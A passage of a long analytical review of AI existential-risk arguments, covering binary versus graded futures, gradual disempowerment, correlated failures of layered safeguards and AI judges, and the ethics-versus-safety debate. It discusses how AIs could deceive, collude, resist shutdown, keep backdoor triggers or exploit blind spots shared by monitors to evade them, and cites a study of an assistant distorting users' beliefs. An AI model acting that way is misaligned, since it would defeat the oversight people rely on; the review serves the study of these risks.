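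A method that leads to this result probably gives too much weight to extreme theories, but philosophers don't agree on a better one. The argument from uncertainty is therefore weaker than the one about sharing resources, which doesn't depend on comparing moral theories.

### Forecasts with and without two peaks

Lovre's essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* makes a plainer case against two peaks. It starts from a deliberately simplified story common on LessWrong, in which the future is near-utopia if we solve alignment and extinction if we don't. In that story, a person's whole forecast consists of p(doom) and a date.

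Lovre instead expects the future to look more like the present, a compromise among many people and groups. Lovre thinks superintelligence will probably arrive gradually, after weaker AIs have already changed the world and made it more resilient. AI may be superhuman at mathematics or science without being superhuman at everything. Alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity probably won't use it to pursue a grand moral ideal, such as working out what everyone would want if they were wiser and better informed. People may also be able to trade with AIs. Lovre only sketches these reasons, and each is open to dispute, but together they make a world between ruin and utopia believable. They also lead Lovre to work that p(doom) leaves out, such as building AI advisers that don't flatter people and taking the welfare of AIs seriously.

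Other forecasters do expect two peaks. In the comments on *How binary is longterm value?* (Grilo, 2022), William Kiely estimates that the best future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ happy people per century. In forecasting the size of the future economy, Kiely puts a lot of weight near the maximum, a lot on values close to zero relative to it, and much less in between. Kiely doubts that a plausible forecast over so many orders of magnitude could be anything other than roughly binary.

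Grilo replied that a forecast could be spread out on a logarithmic scale. The possible values could then cover a huge range without making the future binary. For example, if the forecast gave equal probability to each of 42 orders of magnitude, about 95% of the probability would lie below 1% of the maximum. On an ordinary graph this would look like a spike at zero, with no second spike at the top. Half of the expected value would come from futures worth less than half the maximum, so it would matter a great deal whether a good future reached 20% or 80% of the maximum.

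In the same thread, Zach Stein-Perlman gave "substantial credence" to the upper peak, a future at least 99% as good as the best possible one. Charlie Guthmann replied that this would require a single society, or several with the same correct values, to control all the space we could reach, agree on what to do with it, and start before wasting more than about 1% of the available time. Stein-Perlman does expect strong coordination, and rapid progress by astronomical standards, but without that coordination a future this good seems very unlikely.

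### How much is left to gain after survival

If Dichotomy is false, improving the futures in which we survive could add a lot of value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an example in which we have an 80% chance of survival, and the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk.

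These results depend heavily on the inputs. With a 50% chance of survival and a future worth 90% of the best possible one, removing the risk would be worth nine times as much as perfecting the future. The comparison also leaves out how hard each task is. MacAskill thinks that improving good futures may be harder, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

Smaller improvements matter to the far future only if they last. One could defend Maxipok by saying that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade, even those of world wars and dictatorships. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a different rule: maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule wouldn't favour work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation without us.

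They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check that their goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled other stars might be able to hold them indefinitely, because the distances make attacks difficult. A dictator who held power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to make the regime permanent. Nobody knows how likely any of this is, but a defender of Maxipok would need to be quite confident that it won't happen.

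MacAskill and Assadi would therefore replace Maxipok with the broader aim of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that do occur. For example, governments could write expiry dates into major treaties, or agree not to claim resources in space until people have had time to decide how to share them.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that this argument defeats a version of Maxipok that Bostrom probably didn't hold. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and one counterexample doesn't refute it. Before discarding it, he would want practical guidance for finding something better and an argument that people who followed that guidance would do more good.

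Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with a future less than 10% as good as we could have had without them. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and anyone who followed Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

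This removes some of the practical disagreement, because both sides would work to prevent a permanent dictatorship, whether or not they called it an existential catastrophe. But the argument depends heavily on the word "most", and Cotton-Barratt offers the claim as an intuition. The exceptions could also be disproportionately important if they are the cases that people can most easily influence.

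A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, raised the separate problem that we don't know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI development, while others want to press on and solve alignment before a less careful developer builds a dangerous system. Maxipok doesn't help decide between these approaches. But the same uncertainty affects the alternatives to Maxipok, since it is at least as hard to predict which treaty or constitution will improve the world in a thousand years.

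The weaker Dichotomy justifies using Maxipok as a first rule of thumb, but not as the only criterion. A planner could follow Maxipok for most decisions and do the fuller calculation whenever a measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe by making something else permanent, as the world government would.

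## One decisive event or a slow build-up of harm

People who agree on which futures would be existential catastrophes can still expect very different routes to them. Most of the stark accounts of AI describe a sudden takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord includes suddenness in his definition of a catastrophe, which is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. He calls it "the point where we failed".

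In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as an example of what she calls the decisive view. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down institutions, markets and trust until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

An example with invented numbers shows how smaller harms can make collapse more likely. Suppose the chance of a shock bigger than size s in a given year is 1 in 2ˢ. A society that can absorb shocks up to size 10 has about a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. If smaller harms lower its limit to 5, the chance rises to about 3%, even though the shocks are no bigger than before.

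Ord could reply that the final shock is still a decisive event, but looking only for such shocks would miss most of what went wrong. A doctor who looks only for infections would similarly miss the years of illness that left a patient weak enough to die from a mild one. Other writers have taken up Kasirzadeh's distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, sorts society-wide risks into decisive and accumulative ones.

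### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In the story, personalised propaganda and fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small private labs use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried a basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

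Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Each government is busy with its own crisis, so nobody coordinates a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

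Kasirzadeh's story better explains how a collapse could spread than why nobody could recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so tight connections alone don't make a collapse permanent. The wars at the end of her story would probably have to be the main reason nobody could recover.

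### Losing influence without a takeover

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and several co-authors described a slow route that needs no collapse in their paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They also presented it at a leading machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because these systems needed people to function, and that this protection disappears if AI can replace people in all three.

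In the economy, companies would replace workers and then managers with AI, because rivals that did so would be cheaper and faster. People would lose their wages, and with them their power to strike or to influence what companies produce.

In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and would keep many of them company. Until now, beliefs that left their followers unable to work have tended to die out. Once AI does the work, beliefs that harm people could spread without that disadvantage.

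States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration and police would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. It might be efficient and still hold elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical state like this in about 2049, where elected representatives approve whatever algorithms recommend.

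Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want to protect human jobs, for example, but AI companies would have more money to lobby against such protections and to pay for media that made them sound backward. A public that had grown fond of its AI companions might then vote to give AIs more authority. In this account, all of this could happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it.

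People disagree about where the spiral would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If that's right, sharing the profits from AI wouldn't be enough, because people might still come to believe they ought to hand over control.

### Would people notice and stop it?

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that slow harms leave time to react. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will resist. A gradual loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, perhaps with help from very capable AIs, so Davidson would leave most of the work on it until later.

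He also doubts that everyone would lose power. If nobody earned wages, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. So he expects a few people to end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that all humans losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

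Kulveit replied, in the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Human shareholders could end up in the same position, and they would depend entirely on the state to protect their property. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, an option they wouldn't have if nobody needed workers.

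Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after trying to keep theirs, and later kings gave way partly because they had learned from those executions. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal and real power can diverge, but it is a poor example of a smooth transition.

In reply to the point about deals, a second co-author said that leaders might see the danger and accept it. They might, for example, choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI act freely afterwards. Anyone who refused such a bargain would fall behind those who took it. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the benefits.

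Slow harm also attracts less attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that there may be no single event to show people what is happening. Governments in the 2049 scenario keep turning to visible emergencies instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that small reductions in human control in the armed forces could go undetected until people had given up their authority.

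Davidson is probably right that a slow problem is easier to study while it is happening. But in arguing for waiting, he assumes that people will still be able to reverse the problem once they agree it is serious. Governments have had decades of warning about climate change and have responded too slowly, even though they still have the power to act.

Davidson also worked out a stronger version of the argument. In it, AIs don't seek power but are only partly aligned, and they divert more than 99% of what they produce to worthless projects of their own. People who use them still outcompete people who don't, and adopt ideologies that justify the waste. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He doubts it partly because millions of AIs could be working on alignment in the meantime, so the problem might not last. One of the original paper's co-authors replied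 that companies might know how to build a better-aligned AI and still not use it, because it performed worse.

### If a takeover comes first

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, as long as "nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". He thinks faster failures are quite possible, especially if the first critical try at aligning superintelligence fails.

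This makes the slow route less likely to run its full course, but doesn't rule it out. If it takes 30 years and the chance of a takeover is 3% each year, there is about a 40% chance that no takeover interrupts it. The two dangers also overlap, because an AI that wanted power would find it much easier to seize in a country that had already put AI in charge of its banks, ministries and army.

### Resistance and the problem of testing

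Both slow accounts are hard to test, because a society that was gradually losing control might look for years like one that was just getting richer. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity of her account an advantage, since the world is complicated, and proposes monitoring for warning signs and critical thresholds. She doesn't specify where those thresholds are, so an optimist and a pessimist could each interpret the same ten years of data as support for their own view.

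Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more specifically that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows them down. People usually fight back against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects reversals and diverging paths instead of a single worldwide decline. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before such AI arrives.

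This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI could end that need. People may therefore have to win protections early, while strikes still work.

### Models and measurements from 2026

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned one part of the slow route, the loss of skills, into equations. Let H be human capability, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability then changes at the rate

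dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves and is faster if they already have some skill. The second is forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI's ability, K, is higher than H, and when other people are delegating too.

In simulations, capability stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.8, but fell to about 0.16 when K reached 0.9. Recovery was very slow because people with no skill left have little to build on. With ε at 0.01, such people would relearn about 25 times more slowly than people at the halfway point, even if everybody stopped using AI. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved much more of their skill.

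The learning and forgetting equation fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well. But those scores changed gradually, and the model used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, so we can't tell from them whether there is a sudden collapse at high levels of AI ability.

People can lose a skill without losing power. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still decides where to go. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Who's in Charge?* and try to measure something closer to disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few later regretted messages Claude had written for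 them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI's behaviour changed or a different mix of people sent feedback. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. That fits the worry that companies competing to please their customers will encourage dependence, but it falls far short of showing that humanity is losing control of its economies or governments.

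### More routes, but not necessarily more endings

A forecaster who asks only about takeover leaves out the chance that humanity loses control slowly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover this century, and a 15% chance of slow but permanent disempowerment if there is no takeover. The total chance that humanity permanently loses control is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5%, which is more than twice the chance of a takeover.

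A slow build-up of harm could still have the same outcome as one decisive event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back. An AI could impose this by force in a week, or people could bring it about over fifty years by delegating to AI. Someone who expects either ruin or triumph can therefore accept everything in the slow accounts and treat them as a second way to reach ruin.

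A slow process would count against the two-outcome claim only if it stopped partway and stayed there. Davidson's small ruling elite might be one such ending. Another might be Europe keeping its courts and schools under human control for good while other regions handed theirs to AI. Kulveit and colleagues would expect arrangements like this to be temporary, because they think those who resist handing over control will eventually lose out to those who don't. If governments could enforce an agreement to end that competition, people might keep a limited share of power indefinitely.

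## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a safe system?

No known safeguard reliably prevents either a sudden takeover or a slow loss of control on its own. AI developers therefore increasingly use layered safeguards, also called defence in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they combine protections in training and at deployment with monitoring afterwards. For example, a company might train a model to refuse to help with weapons, filter its answers in case the training fails, and watch for suspicious accounts in case the filter fails too.

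People often picture a set of safeguards as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only if holes in all the slices line up. The International AI Safety Report uses a diagram like this for AI, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

If the Swiss cheese model of layered safeguards is right, no safeguard has to be perfect, which counts against the view that AI safety needs a single solution. But an extra safeguard helps only if it catches failures that the others miss.

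### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose there are N safeguards, each fails with probability q, and disaster happens only if they all fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is q^N. Millidge used this reasoning in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) to argue for many partial solutions, but the post misprints the formula as (1 − p(failure))^N, which is the chance that every safeguard works. For ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, that chance is about 35%.

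Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that has a 0.01 chance of failing with ten that each have a 0.1 chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 0.1. So the ten weaker safeguards could be a hundred million times safer than the single one or ten times more dangerous, depending on how their failures are related.

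Most real sets of safeguards are somewhere between these extremes. They may fail separately most of the time but share a weakness to some common cause, such as a power cut that turns off every alarm in a building. A simple model illustrates this. Let c be the probability of a condition that defeats every layer, and assume that the layers are otherwise independent. Then the probability that they all fail is

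P = c + (1 − c)·q^N.

With invented values of q = 0.1 and c = 0.01, P is about 0.109 with one layer, 0.020 with two, 0.011 with three and 0.010 with ten. The second layer removes more than 80% of the risk, but the fourth to tenth together remove less than a tenth of what is left after three. Extra layers can't bring the risk below c, but halving c would bring the risk with three layers down to about 0.006.

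Eslamimehr (2026) proposes a design for AI guardrails, *SAGE*, and proves an upper limit of the same form. This limit can guarantee that the risk is below some target only if c is also below that target, however good the layers are. For a target of one in ten billion, the chance that, say, a company in a hurry skips all its safety checks would have to be less than one in ten billion. It's hard to imagine what evidence could show that about any organisation run by people.

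Much of the disagreement over layers is about c, the chance that a common cause defeats all of them at once. Critics of the stark view think c is fairly small, at least for the AIs of the next few years. Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence is itself a common cause, because it could get past every layer. If c is 0.9, the risk is about 0.9 whether there are ten layers or a thousand. Someone who believes this can reasonably dismiss extra layers and still care a great deal about anything that lowers c, such as not building the superintelligence yet.

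P is also only the risk on a single occasion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that even a very small failure rate can lead to many failures when people use a system millions of times. If the chance of failure were one in ten billion per use, a billion independent uses would carry about a 10% chance of at least one failure. That risk is tolerable if failures are small and people can learn from them, but not if one failure would leave no chance to recover.

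### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai call the older approach to alignment, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique, the "unitary model of AI safety". They prefer defence in depth. They argue that preventing a catastrophe requires very high reliability, and that no technique can be arbitrarily reliable because fallible people write the code and physical devices break down. But they knew of no dedicated study of which alignment techniques share weaknesses, so they made a first attempt at one.

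They judged seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, often because the safer system performs worse.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AIs work together to undermine the safeguards.
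- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Hard judging: checking a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
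| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers using written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than the supervisor | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
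| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty, and change them | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined work | Cost, bad generalisation |

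Of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai mark 27 as failures, 19 as safe and 3 as unclear. The three techniques that are cheapest to use with today's models are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, and they may fail under almost all the same conditions. Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two, so a company that used all three might get much less extra protection than it expected. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which human feedback and two other standard methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

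Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because bad generalisation is the only weakness they share. Dung and Mai want more research on whether developers can combine them. On paper, Scientist AI and representation engineering make an even better pair, because they share no weaknesses even if the unclear cases count as failures. But if nobody paid for Scientist AI, representation engineering would be the only safeguard left, and a model that had learned early to deceive might defeat it. A pair with no shared weakness can still fail, because the conditions that defeat each safeguard can occur together.

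Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to bad generalisation, which Dung and Mai consider one of the most pressing research problems. They also suggest governments fund work on Scientist AI, since companies that did this work would risk falling behind their rivals. They would like developers to keep some methods in reserve in case, for example, models start to resist being shut down.

Dung and Mai's analysis rests on argument, not experiments, and they call it highly exploratory. They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising because these work so differently. A company's full set of safeguards may therefore be more varied than the table suggests. A few of the table's entries also conflict with the paper's text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion but mark it as safe from both. They also call high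 capability a failure mode of Scientist AI but mark it as unclear. Following the text would raise the number of failures from 27 to 30.

A bigger limitation is that nearly every entry is a yes or a no. A technique with a 2% chance of failing under some condition could get the same mark as one with a 90% chance. Suppose two techniques each independently fail 10% of the time when capability jumps. Dung and Mai would count this as a shared failure mode, but the two would fail together only 1% of the time. The table is useful for finding possible common causes, but we can't use it to estimate c.

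### How often AI systems fail together

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes. One group repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same programming task to AI coding agents. They then took the 48 programs that passed a first check and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times. Many of them contained the same geometry error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains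 them.

The extra programs still helped. When programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily overrules a single bad program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting gave 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

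Developers also use AI models as judges of other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

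k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent votes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. The full panel did no better than its best member, give or take a fraction of a percentage point.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, likewise estimates that a panel of 21 versions of AI judges was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge, so even highly correlated judges can be worth combining.

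Layering differs from voting because a set of layers fails only if every layer misses the problem, while a vote fails if most of the judges are wrong. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested layers on 560 actions that a safeguard should stop an AI agent from taking. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did.

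Pairing a judge with a fixed list of rules worked much better than pairing two judges. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions, slightly more than either judge. Together, the rules and one of the judges missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what we would expect if their misses were independent. By Yang's stricter measure, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and a judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1.

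Yang also added more rules to the rule list, which then missed 20% fewer actions. The extra rules did not improve a stack that included three judges, because the judges were already catching those cases. A developer who tested each safeguard separately would have counted the extra rules as progress.

This supports Dung and Mai's view that researchers should often favour techniques that fail differently from the rest, even over more reliable ones. But Yang's statistical tests didn't establish that the rules and judges are independent. The rules also missed 53% of what they should have caught in a set of actions they weren't designed for, and independence is of little use when a layer misses that much.

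Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. Yang found no clear benefit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly.

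The reason is that shared errors also depend on how accurate each model is. If two safeguards miss a share p₁ and p₂ of problems, and their errors have correlation r, they both miss

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from about 4.2% to 3.3%. If the second safeguard is less accurate, that could easily cancel the gain. Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This reduced shared errors from 13% to 9%, but only because the method was more accurate, as the errors were no more independent than before.

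Even safeguards that use different types of judge may fail together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another kind of automated judge. Developers therefore have to measure how often their safeguards fail together, because they can't work it out from how different the safeguards look.

None of these experiments included an AI trying to get past the safeguards. Such an AI would have reason to look for the 5.2% of actions that both of Yang's judges missed, and we could then learn very little from the average miss rate.

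### When one strong layer is better

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, describes becoming suspicious of layered defenses because people only ever seemed to praise them. Delaney accepts that they have advantages. The first improvements to each layer often take the fewest resources, and even a layer that fails can delay an attacker or raise an alarm.

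Delaney worries most about a capable adversary, who can examine every layer and attack each at its weakest point. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a government's hackers, because they can use flaws that nobody else knows about. One very secure layer would be better. The commenter Chris Leong said more bluntly that you can't put six children in front of a tank and call it defence in depth.

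Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, is more hopeful about defending against attackers. In his mathematical model, the number of defences needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers, and attackers who resemble each other are easier to stop. This might help against a thousand copies of the same AI, which would probably share blind spots. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, where the problem is the attacker's skill.

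Layers also compete for resources. Someone with only one researcher may achieve more by assigning them to a single layer, because a little work on each of several may achieve nothing. Some defences also achieve much more than others with the same resources. Delaney suggests that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, speeding up vaccines might have been a better investment than adding more masks, lockdowns and contact tracing.

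Adding layers also makes a system more complicated, and interactions between them can create new weaknesses. To show that a superintelligence is aligned, Delaney would far prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step to many vaguer ones. Delaney admits that such arguments are hard to find and that even a strong one could contain an unnoticed flaw.

The commenter zeshen replied that safety engineers don't normally treat this as a choice between many leaky barriers and a single solid one. The Swiss cheese model means that even a barrier you think is excellent should have a backup, and it doesn't justify building weak ones. Delaney answered that resources are limited, so people do have to choose.

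Both are right, and their advice is compatible. By the formula for two safeguards, two layers that each miss 10% of problems, with a correlation of 0.4, together miss 4.6%. If the same money would buy one layer that misses only 1%, that layer is the better purchase. But once a developer has it, adding one of the 10% layers would reduce the misses to about 0.4% if the correlation were 0.1. So it makes sense to buy the strong layer first and then keep adding others.

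But nobody knows how to build the strong layer for a superintelligence. Delaney suspects this is partly why weaker layers are so attractive. Aligning a superintelligence seems so hard that researchers may avoid the problem and build many smaller defences instead. A company could then have excellent safeguards for its current models but no plan for a model that can get past them all.

Delaney makes one exception, because weaker AIs might do the alignment research for us, and calls this probably the main reasonable plan. The safeguards would then only have to keep the weaker AIs safe and honest until the work is finished, and would never have to hold against a superintelligence.

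## Two camps in the public debate, and what stark messages do

Layered safeguards protect people only if companies pay for them and governments require them. Public pressure could help with both, but the people best placed to apply it often seem to belong to two hostile camps, one worried about the harm AI does now and the other about extinction.

### Ethics against safety

The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who also wanted to reduce the harm AI does to society. They thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

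Bristow and colleagues list the two camps' criticisms of each other. The "Ethics" camp accuses "Alignment" of believing the industry's hype, of drawing its members mostly from well-off, highly educated white men, and of diverting money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. The "Alignment" camp replies that its critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without good arguments, and that if that danger is real, working only on biased algorithms might be futile.

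Some of the differences are real. The most basic is probably over how likely AI is to escape human control. People in Alignment generally think it will eventually be possible to build agents that nobody can control, while people in Ethics think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The two groups also tend to have different values. Alignment research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics research gives priority to those who are already worse off. The groups might therefore disagree about how to spend a budget even if they agreed on every forecast.

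Both camps think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and both blame competition and weak accountability. They also support many of the same policies. For example, a law that let outside experts test a model before its release could please both someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears an AI takeover.

Even the camps' names are misleading. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes a man the police wrongly arrest because of a biased algorithm, though he would surely say his safety was at stake. "Long-term" is a poor name for a danger that might arrive within ten years.

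Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when people's opinions line up into mutually exclusive groups, and they have long considered it a risk factor for destructive conflict. In a field with little sorting, a researcher who fears extinction may also campaign against biased policing, and can explain each group to the other. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators". The majority on any one question also includes people in the minority on another, which gives it a reason to treat minorities well. Once everyone has sorted into two camps, the same people win or lose together on every question.

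Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions assign different dangers to different departments, that the camps work on joint projects, and that governments and companies consult the public. They also want people to acknowledge when they agree with the other side, and to test disputed claims where they can. Their evidence comes largely from press articles, blogs and social media, and they withheld some references to protect individuals. This evidence shows that the hostility exists, but not how many researchers share it.

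### From two camps to many

A 2023 post on LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, argued that the debate has three sides. "Doomers" fear that AI will end the world, "realists" fear what powerful people and companies will do with it, and "boosters" fear that regulation will deprive everyone of its benefits. Each group disagrees with the other two on one important question.

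| Question | Doomers | Realists | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should existential risk be a major worry now? | Yes | No | No |
| Could AGI arrive within a few years? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | Yes | Yes | No |

A 2023 public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat was hard to follow, partly because the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued the same side for different reasons. LeCun thought engineers would solve the technical problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation.

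Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but the post covers only three of them. One commenter pointed out that it omits the heads of the leading AI companies, who say AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. The commenter also noted that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worries about both extinction and the abuse of power.

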